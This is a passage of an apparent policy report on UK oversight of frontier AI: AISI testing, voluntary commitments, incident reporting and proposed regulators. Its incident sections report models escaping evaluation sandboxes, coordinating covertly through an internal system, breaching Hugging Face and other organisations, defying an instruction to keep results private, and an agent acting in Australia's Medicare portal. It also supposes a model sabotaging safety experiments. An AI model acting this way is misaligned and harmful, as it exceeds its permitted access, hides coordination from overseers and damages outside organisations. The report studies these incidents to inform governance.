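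The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch, even though doing so can be expensive. But OpenAI decided what counted as refusing enough, and a rival might have decided differently. The example also concerns release, and Booth-Smith's assurance covered only deployed models. A company could truthfully say that everything it sells is safe while its staff use a more dangerous model it has never sold.

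### Checking what developers claim

The committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, as AISI had found with Mythos 5.1 in September. A completed AISI test also does not officially confirm a developer's claims. Infobae reported that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models.

The committee had also asked the four companies in writing about AISI's access to training data. Access to this data could help testers understand a worrying result. If a model gives good answers about dangerous viruses, for example, the data might show whether the developer had tried to remove material about them before training. Developers can act on such findings more easily early in development, because retraining a finished model can take months.

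None of the published commitments or memoranda specifically promises AISI access to a model that the developer intends to keep for its own use. Existing policy also gives regulators little reason to look for one. In reply to an April 2026 parliamentary question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan, the AI minister, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Hansard. A model in training has no customers, and if its developer uses it only in California, there may be no use in Britain for a regulator to examine.

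### Why use inside the company matters

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee of its parent, the OpenAI Foundation, may oversee them. An AISI test before release would come near the end of internal deployment, when OpenAI's employees might already have been using the model for some time.

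Models inside a company can be more dangerous than the products it sells, because researchers often work with versions that lack the public safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could use such a version for a large cyberattack, or how an outsider could break in and gain access to it.

Models also help to build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. If a model put subtle errors into safety experiments, whether by accident or because its training had gone wrong, its developer might draw the wrong conclusions about the next model and pass it to AISI with a misleading account of its risks. This danger is hypothetical, and the incidents of 2026 were more straightforward.

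Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Developers have to run some risky tests to find out what their models can do, and AISI itself tests models with the safeguards off, so requiring outside approval for every experiment could slow safety research. But outsiders have a strong claim to some say over these tests when a failure can damage their computers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such a failure to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

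### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The models got round the sandbox and reached the internet. They also turned an internal software system into an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate, as Avcioglu reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

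Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It said none of its own customers' data had been affected.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, models in testing had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

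A pre-release test by AISI would probably not have prevented the breach. An internal research model carried out most of it, and would not have had a pre-release test if OpenAI never planned to release it. AISI could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, but might easily have seen nothing wrong. In AISI's tests with live internet access that July, Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs. If that were its true rate and every run were independent, the chance of no such action in ten runs would be (34/35)^10, or about 75%.

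AISI would also have been testing the model rather than the sandbox. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems in late May would have had a better chance of spotting the problem, because the main warning sign was that agents which should have been offline had reached the internet.

OpenAI had disclosed a separate case the day before it announced the Hugging Face breach. An unreleased model, told to keep its test results private, had hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Here too, the behaviour came to light while the model was still in internal use, and OpenAI withdrew it over safety concerns.

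### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). IBTimes UK also reported the disclosure. The breaches happened during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The case raises a harder question about scrutiny because AISI had seen one of these models.

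Hansard records that AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, and a suitable test could well have revealed the tendency behind the breaches. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 AISI runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would include at least one case about 90% of the time. This calculation applies only to tests like those in July, in which the agents could reach the real internet. On a closed practice network, a model would have no outside organisation to attack.

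AISI would still not have learned about the breaches by finding the tendency. The faulty evaluations began about two months before Mythos 5 launched, so some damage may have occurred before AISI's test. AISI also could not have found out what the internal model had done by testing Mythos 5.

The immediate cause was how Anthropic had set up its evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar mistake in July, when it gave models live internet access. In October, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued its unsanctioned attack and what this meant for oversight. Outside testing can help developers understand such behaviour, but each organisation that runs a powerful model is another place from which it can escape.

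### The Australian Medicare portal

A third case is the OpenAI agent's activity in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Carla Baker, this activity took months to detect and disclose. The Commons committee counted access to government systems among the incidents that had damaged public trust in AI.

AISI might have found before release that the model behind the agent tended to stray outside its task. But it would have had little chance of discovering what had happened in Australia, because the evidence would have been in the records of OpenAI and the Australian authorities. OpenAI had not yet noticed the activity, so it could not have warned AISI about it during a test.

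### No duty to report

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, and whether he thought they were adequate. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Some existing duties may apply, such as when hackers obtain personal data, but SCL notes that reporting arrangements are fragmented.

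OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it had detected the breach, but the public did not find out until eight weeks after the first escape, which happened in late May. That escape was a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but apparently did not. Companies have little commercial reason to publicise near misses, but other developers can learn from them. If OpenAI had reported the escape in May, Anthropic might have checked its own evaluations sooner. Those evaluations had been going wrong since April, and Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until the end of July.

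A reporting duty would therefore need to cover training and internal tests, including failures that hurt nobody. Before the October hearing, MPs planned to ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive AI behaviour and loss of human control, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Duff Gordon said some rules should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting.

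IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that developers should be transparent about risks and report incidents. These were aims for an international agreement in late 2027. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might create some duties sooner, depending on its final wording and later regulations.

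### When employees know more than the authorities

If a developer doesn't report a problem, its employees may be the only people who can. Former employees told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns. An employee who owns shares in the developer, for example, could lose a lot of money if a public warning delayed its next product.

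Some employees do speak publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, LBC reported. These warnings attracted wide attention and helped to prompt the hearing. But they were general, and an authority deciding whether to intervene would need to know about a particular model, a failed test or a missing safeguard. Confidentiality agreements are most likely to cover this kind of information.

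British employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety, but it gives little help to an engineer in California. Even in London, an employee worried about internal deployment might struggle to name a legal duty the company had broken, because the law sets no safety threshold for unreleased models, and would then have to argue that the model endangered someone's health or safety.

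AISI's staff may also know about problems. Mint reported that they discuss their worries about new systems privately, but their non-disclosure agreements limit what they can tell anyone else. Developers have reason to insist on secrecy, because the details of a weakness could help an attacker. This secrecy means Parliament may not hear about a serious problem even after a government employee has found it.

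### What happens if AISI finds a model dangerous?

At the hearing, de Zoete confirmed that AISI cannot stop a release it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

Duff Gordon said OpenAI would immediately investigate a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies, and could pause training, pause deployment or abandon the release. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported both promises.

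These are more specific than the general assurance that developers won't release unsafe models. But Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and OpenAI would decide what to do after its investigation. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety. If the peer's unconfirmed claim about Fable 5 was right, such a disagreement had already happened in June.

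On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No UK authority can control that stage of development. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and no British body had to agree that it was enough.

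Both companies added that they can't always switch a model off, because other firms sometimes run their models on computers that the developer doesn't fully control. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic accepted AISI's warning, it might need the other firm's help to withdraw the model.

### Open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model loses all control over it. Filters on the developer's own servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing harmful requests. Testing before release is especially valuable for these models because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards.

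The government's published memoranda are with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the committee observed that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models. AISI might learn about one of these only when it is available to download, too late to test it before release. The committee expects these models' low price and ease of use to speed up adoption worldwide, so systems that no British body has tested could become common in the UK economy.

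Once an open-weight model's parameters are public, AISI staff can examine it without anyone's permission and more freely than they can examine most closed models. But if they found that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon, they could only warn other parts of government and the public.

Developers can try to build in protection that survives publication, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, removing the intended knowledge without much harm to the rest. It also found that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further. Anyone can publish a retrained version, so even a good test of the original model would not show how dangerous the versions derived from it are.

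Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models may trail the leading systems at hacking by only five to seven months (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 4 June 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by that estimate open models would reach a similar level between September and November. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run, came out in November 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open model could match it between April and June 2027.

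AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.1 over a five-month gap (2^(5/4.7)) and about 2.8 over a seven-month gap, so open models would manage tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models could. Both figures are estimates, and leading models have since improved faster than the February trend.

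The delay gives Britain some warning, because when AISI tests a closed model, it also learns roughly what anyone may be able to download half a year later. Losing access to a model such as Mythos 5.1 shortens that warning. Organisations can use the time to secure their computers, but only if, as the committee noted, they can identify which systems have a newly discovered flaw and install the fix.

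## Should pre-release testing be compulsory, and who should hold the power?

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but by the start of December 2026 the government had introduced no bill to do so. Ministers still preferred voluntary testing, while two parliamentary committees had called for a new law and a new statutory body. Most published proposals would require developers to disclose more before release. Their supporters disagree about who should be able to stop a model and whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) should have any part in enforcement.

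### A promise without a bill

Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the previous Conservative government's conditions for legislating. Ministers would act if existing protections were no longer adequate and they had found a targeted remedy, they weren't confident that every relevant company would keep its voluntary promises, and existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risk. All of these had to be true, so a company breaking its promises would not have been enough on its own.

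Those promises were already in doubt. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a May 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused, and treated a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The agreement's wording was probably too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

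Labour's manifesto was firmer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). By September 2024 officials were drafting a bill. Press reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) suggested that the bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which the government would fund but not run day to day.

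In January 2025 the government told the science committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, so the government was offering AISI a permanent legal basis without the right to demand models.

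The consultation does not appear to have opened by December 2026, and AISI still had no statutory power. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a research paper on British AI policy, records that the government elected in 2024 had not yet kept its promise. In the House of Lords on 4 June 2026, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

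The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) says the report made 20 recommendations and the government had two months to answer them. There was no sign of a published reply by the start of December, more than two weeks after the deadline. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused ministers of lacking urgency. He said a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November, so on the same timetable the government has until mid-January 2027 to answer it.

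Andy Burnham moved a little closer to the committees' position on 30 November. IBTimes UK reported that he proposed four safeguards, including independent expert assessment of how well companies manage risk, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, he said that waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 to respond would be too late. But he presented the safeguards as aims for an international "Manchester Compact" at that summit, and neither outlet reported that he had promised a British bill.

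### Voluntary testing first

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the present system to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He called the combination of AISI's work before release and regulators' checks afterwards "an appropriate starting position", and doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a technology that changes so quickly. He also thought ministers regulate better when they can name the particular harm they want to prevent.

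In August he told Reuters that the priority was to protect the public and that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer did so. IBTimes UK reported that he cared more about the result than about any one mechanism.

This flexibility has advantages, since a law written around the models of 2024 might already need rewriting. But Narayan did not say what would count as failure. Within weeks of his August remarks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and ministers responded with negotiations. AISI was testing new models again by October, so ministers could say that the system had recovered, though a critic could say that it had failed for one of the most important models of the year. Unless ministers define failure in advance, for example by setting a maximum number of missed models, they can describe almost any interruption as temporary.

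Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, also puts testing ahead of regulation. On 30 September he published an article on the Bank's website, "Frontier AI and the question of governance". *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes his concern that, without a way to intervene, the process of models improving themselves "resembles a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". His "sensible starting point" was rigorous testing before and after deployment, to make sure that people can intervene effectively. He thought a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was not the right place to start.

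Bailey was arguing that testing should come before regulation, but Harding (2026) covers the same article under a headline that makes testing sound like a substitute, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*. Bailey's order makes sense because nobody can write a sensible legal limit for an ability they don't know how to measure. However, a test only makes intervention effective if somebody has the power to intervene, and at present the developer holds that power.

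Bailey's interest in international testing follows from his other job as chair of the Financial Stability Board. A month earlier he had told G20 finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

### A narrow law, with AISI outside enforcement

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, wrote its 2024 paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. They supported a law limited to frontier safety, provided the government also gave existing regulators more money, expertise and powers. The law would put risk-management and reporting duties on well-resourced developers and exempt small ones. Parliament would leave the details, such as thresholds and the terms of access to models, to bodies that could update them.

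AISI would become independent of ministers and have its own legal basis, but it would not regulate. The paper argues that enforcement would threaten AISI's "status as a trusted, independent technical body". AISI would develop the science and the standards, while developers would remain responsible for showing that their models were safe, often by hiring outside assessors. A new regulator might eventually be necessary. The contributors disagreed about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps with ministers holding temporary powers in the meantime.

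The argument for taking time over a regulator has weakened since the paper was written. The paper accepted that frontier models then posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, and concluded that those risks didn't yet justify restrictive regulation. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's newest model had taken over AISI's hardest practice network in every run. This result doesn't weaken the argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement.

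### AISI as a licensing authority

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction, wants AISI itself to become the regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* points out that the government had already promised AISI a statutory role. But the January 2025 reply shows that ministers had promised something much weaker than the power to license.

Under this proposal, a developer would need a licence before training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs). It would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down. Cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a second kind of licence and have to check who their customers were. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third, granted automatically if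 they didn't significantly increase the model's abilities. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

A data centre running exactly at the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform the 10^25 calculations that trigger a training licence. To finish in 100 days, it would need to be about 12 times as powerful. The data-centre licence would therefore inform the regulator about data centres much less powerful than frontier training requires, but it would also cover many operators who have nothing to do with frontier models, since a hundred or so high-end AI chips can reach the threshold.

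ControlAI would also ban AI systems of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would forbid something developers already do every day, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Supporters might reply that the ban should cover this work, because the self-improvement that worries Bailey starts with it. But the regulator would need a workable way to distinguish a model that fixes a spelling mistake in a training program from one that designs its successor.

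### A separate regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to deal with the ten gaps it identified. According to SCL, the bill would create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. A significant change to a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

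The committee would have ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI give them technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. It thinks companies and the public are entitled to know who sets a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. It also insists that talks on an international agreement must not delay protection at home, which puts it at odds with the Prime Minister, whose main proposals are international.

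The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new AI Bill, but it is concerned with different dangers, such as discrimination, intrusive profiling and automated decisions that people can't challenge. Its bill would sort AI systems by risk and require prior approval for those with a high risk of harming human rights. It would also ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable harm, with heavier duties for those with more influence over the result. Sobel wants a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

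A model that can hack into a hospital might need approval under this scheme, because an attack could endanger patients' lives. But it is unclear from the committee's summary whether approval would depend on what a model can do or on what a customer plans to do with it. If planned use is the test, a powerful general-purpose model with no particular use could still be released without approval.

Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on UK AI regulation, argues on practical grounds for regulating the model as well as its uses. If the state wants chatbots to resist attempts to get round their safeguards, he says, it is easier to ask a few developers once than to ask thousands of business customers who lack the skill to make the changes. He compares this to road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

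The table compares the six positions. "Left open" means that the published accounts of a proposal don't settle the point.

| Position | Duty to notify | Right to test | Power to stop | Who decides | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | None | By agreement | None on general safety grounds | The developer | AISI tests before release; regulators act mostly afterwards |
| Bailey | Left open | Wants rigorous testing; legal basis left open | Wants intervention to be possible; holder left open | Left open | Before and after deployment |
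| Tony Blair Institute | Reporting duties for large developers | Terms of access left to later rules | None for AISI; perhaps a later regulator | Ministers, regulators and expert bodies | Before release, with monitoring afterwards |
| ControlAI | Developers must apply for a licence | Details left open | AISI could refuse a licence or order a shutdown | A board within AISI | Before, during and after development |
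| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Developers of designated systems must support their safety claims and report incidents | Independent evaluators get meaningful access | Regulator could pause training, block deployment or suspend a service | Ministers set limits; regulator enforces them | Training, testing, internal use, release and later changes |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Transparency duties, and applications for approval of some high-risk systems | Criticises the lack of one; details left open | Bans on some uses; refusal of approval for some systems | Law sets the bans; a single statutory body oversees the rest | Whole life of the system |

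### Would compulsion cost AISI the developers' trust?

If AISI could punish companies, they might send lawyers to meetings that engineers used to attend. AISI would lose something valuable if meetings like those it held regularly with OpenAI's staff in 2025 became shorter and more guarded.

Ritchie calls this a serious concern, but replies that AISI already keeps companies' secrets from Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, and that financial regulation dealt with a similar problem decades ago. He also worries that developers, who currently get a useful free service from AISI, may have less reason to share their models as these become more dangerous. A developer that ignored an AISI warning about a serious weakness could face a negligence claim, so it might prefer not to know. This is as speculative as the fear of lost trust, since no developer is known to have refused a test for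 that reason.

Voluntary testing hasn't guaranteed access. AISI lacked access to some models in 2024 and to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, though the developers faced no threat from British law on either occasion. These cases don't show how developers would behave if testing were compulsory.

OpenAI accepted the need for some mandatory rules at the October hearing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models. He also wanted outside evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". After these proposals, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a duty to hand over a model would make cooperation impossible.

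However, Amodei was speaking for one company and outlining possible legislation, not responding to a British bill. A developer might accept rules from its own government that it would resist from a foreign one. Companies may also support regulation in general but fight over the details once a draft appears.

The trust argument is strongest for help that no law can secure, such as an engineer volunteering that a model has behaved oddly. Parliament could require a developer to supply a model by a certain date with its filters switched off. So if compulsion did damage trust, AISI would probably still get the models but would learn less from the people who built them. Nobody knows how much less, because no British body has ever had such a power over frontier developers.

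### Can one body both advise and enforce?

ControlAI's plan has the advantage of speed. If AISI's testers found a dangerous ability ten days before a launch, AISI could stop the launch itself. A separate regulator would need AISI's results or time to repeat the tests.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to separate the two. Ritchie proposes strict limits on what AISI could tell the regulator. If those limits stopped AISI from passing on an alarming result, the regulator might allow a release that another part of the state believed was dangerous. Without them, developers would have much the same reason to be guarded as if AISI were the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute faces the same problem because it wants to protect AISI's trusted position but also wants AISI to share information that would help other regulators hold developers to their commitments.

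One solution would be for the regulator to get its evidence from someone other than AISI. The Commons committee wants independent evaluators to check developers' claims, and developers would know from the start that the regulator would see the evaluators' reports. AISI could continue its confidential work and disclose its findings only in an emergency that the law defined in advance. This would cost more, because two sets of experts might have to test the same model.

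Britain has examples of both designs. The Information Commissioner's Office advises and issues fines, while the National Cyber Security Centre only advises. The Tony Blair Institute prefers the example of the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to others. These bodies are only a rough guide, because none has had to decide within days whether to stop a product like a frontier model.

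AISI's own record provides better evidence for separation. If it had been the regulator responsible for containing dangerous models in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests attacked real people and organisations, it would have had to investigate itself. AISI did plan an outside review, but it did so voluntarily and chose the reviewer.

AISI's independence from ministers is a separate issue, and promises of independence are not always kept. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that was supposed to become independent but never did. The institute thinks this made the centre less effective.

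### Who should set the limit?

The Commons committee gives this job to ministers because they answer to Parliament. But a minister who can block models might do so for political reasons, or might approve one to please an ally or attract investment. In the United States, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a government with wide discretion could shut down models whose output it dislikes. Cato wants a clear threshold and a judge to hear the case. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which one department issued without outside review, shows that the worry is reasonable.

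Cato points to a draft law from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds apply to harm a model has already caused. Before release, a regulator would have only test results, such as a model taking over a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, and would have to judge whether that could lead to $1 billion in damage. A clear definition leaves less to argue about, but the decision would still depend on the regulator's judgement, so the right to appeal is as important as the thresholds.

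Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested giving much of the responsibility to the industry. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbroking firms. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could probably pay for experts that a government can't afford. It would also leave the companies with a large say over the limits on their own products, an arrangement the Commons committee wants to end.

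### Could the state hire enough testers?

The growth of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is encouraging. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reported a technical team of just over 30 researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the developers. By September 2026 the team had grown to more than 100.

Compulsory testing would make AISI's workload less predictable, because it can currently choose which models to test. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026. If a full test took 12 specialists four weeks, testing all three at once would take 36 people, about a third of AISI's technical staff, off all other work for that time. The state could manage that occasionally, but not if several other companies launched models in the same month or if every update needed a new test.

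The scope of the law therefore matters more than the number of staff. The Tony Blair Institute's version would cover a few large developers. The human rights committee's version could cover recruitment software, police systems and benefits decisions, which would need many more assessors with different skills. ControlAI's plan would require some kind of licence for every application built on a licensed model. Even if most were approved automatically, someone would have to decide which applications had made the model significantly more capable.

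A new regulator would also compete with AISI for staff. According to the Tony Blair Institute, by 2024 the government had allocated £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI capabilities and £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade. Most of the state's expertise is therefore in AISI, which the Commons committee wants to keep out of enforcement.

Private evaluators could do some of the testing. The Tony Blair Institute suggests the government could help create a market for them by committing in advance to buy their services, and that developers could help pay for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hopes Britain could sell such assurance abroad. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to spot a weak report. Nobody has published a reliable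 estimate of how many it would need.

### Would delay hurt British users and firms?

If British law held a model back for a month while the rest of the world used it, British companies would fall a month behind. The Commons committee's figures give a rough upper limit on the cost. Using estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If Britain were always one month behind on that path, annual output would be about £3.2 billion lower (£38 billion ÷ 12).

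The true cost would almost certainly be much smaller. This calculation uses the highest estimate and assumes that all the gains depend on having the newest model, but a law firm waiting for one can keep using last month's. It also assumes that testing always delays release. If a developer shared its model six weeks before launch, AISI could finish a month-long test without moving the date. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. At least one developer can therefore tolerate a delay of that length when it chooses the timing.

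The committee argues that safeguards would speed up adoption, because people and businesses are reluctant to use AI they don't trust. Polls collected by Ritchie show strong support for regulation. In one, 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator. In another, 79% of even the most hopeful respondents wanted stronger laws. But no poll he cites tests whether people would buy more AI once there was a regulator.

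Delaying a release would do the most harm when the model is also useful for defence. British banks spent months in 2026 asking for Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own systems. If a British regulator had held the model back while criminals abroad could use it, the banks would have faced attacks without it. Ritchie accepts that this argument has some merit but notes that it doesn't apply equally to every danger. Access to the same model may not help defenders much against biological weapons, because making a virus is easier than stopping one. And if a chatbot can too easily be drawn into sexual conversations with children, a British ban would protect British children whatever other countries did.

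A regulator could reduce the harm to cyber defence by staging a model's release, so that banks, hospitals and software makers receive it before the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but it chose the recipients itself and almost all of them were American. A British regulator might have added the NHS and the high-street banks, but it would have needed authority over Anthropic.

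## Could a UK law bind developers based abroad?

A UK law could bind a foreign developer that wants to sell in Britain. Parliament could make early access to a model a condition of selling it to British users, and the European Union already attaches duties to sales in a similar way. The law would be much weaker against a company that keeps a model out of Britain, and nearly useless against one that publishes open weights from abroad. It also couldn't secure access for the AI Security Institute (AISI) if the US government banned a company from sharing its model. Only the US government could lift that ban, and in late 2026 the Trump administration opposed global rules on AI.

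### Writing the law and enforcing it

Parliament can make laws about what companies do in other countries, but British courts assume that it didn't intend to unless the Act makes this clear. The Supreme Court applied this assumption in a 2021 case about KBR, an American engineering group. The Serious Fraud Office had handed a demand for documents to an executive of the group's parent company while she was in London for a meeting. The court held that the demand did not cover documents the parent kept abroad, even though the group had a British subsidiary. A law on frontier AI would therefore need to say explicitly that it covers foreign companies and the models they keep on computers abroad.

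Enforcement is harder, because American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign regulators. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information under the Online Safety Act. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in the United States, and its lawyer had said it would not pay. The company had no British office or assets for Ofcom to pursue.

A British law would therefore get most of its force from what the developer has in Britain and would mind losing.

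### A developer that sells in the UK

Suppose Parliament barred companies from offering a new frontier model to British users until a public body had tested it for four weeks with its filters off. A developer that refused the test would lose its British sales of that model. If it sold the model anyway, a court could order app stores, payment companies and internet providers to cut off the service, as courts can under the Online Safety Act. In a related suggestion, Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency about a model's data "a condition of operating here".

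How strongly this would influence a developer depends on how much it earns in Britain. If British customers provided 4% of its revenue, losing all of them for a month would cost about 0.3% of its annual revenue (4% ÷ 12). The real cost would be lower, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. A developer could therefore afford to wait for the test, but it could also afford to launch late in Britain or not launch there at all.

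The authorities could also put pressure on a foreign developer through its British offices and staff. A regulator could inspect premises in London and question employees, and Parliament could make local managers personally liable for false answers. These measures would work best on Google DeepMind, which has much of its research staff in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, but a local subsidiary may have no authority to hand over a model that its parent keeps in America. A company that found the law too burdensome could also move some staff elsewhere.

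While the US export order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not legally supply Mythos 5 to British customers, so a condition on British sales would not have given AISI access to the model. If British law did require a developer to share a model that American law forbade it to share, the developer would have to break one of the laws or leave the British market.

A British statute might have helped more against the White House's reported informal request in September, because Anthropic could have told American officials that it had to share Claude Opus 5.5 with AISI before selling it in Britain. Anthropic might still have delayed the British launch to please the White House.

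### A developer that withholds its model from the UK

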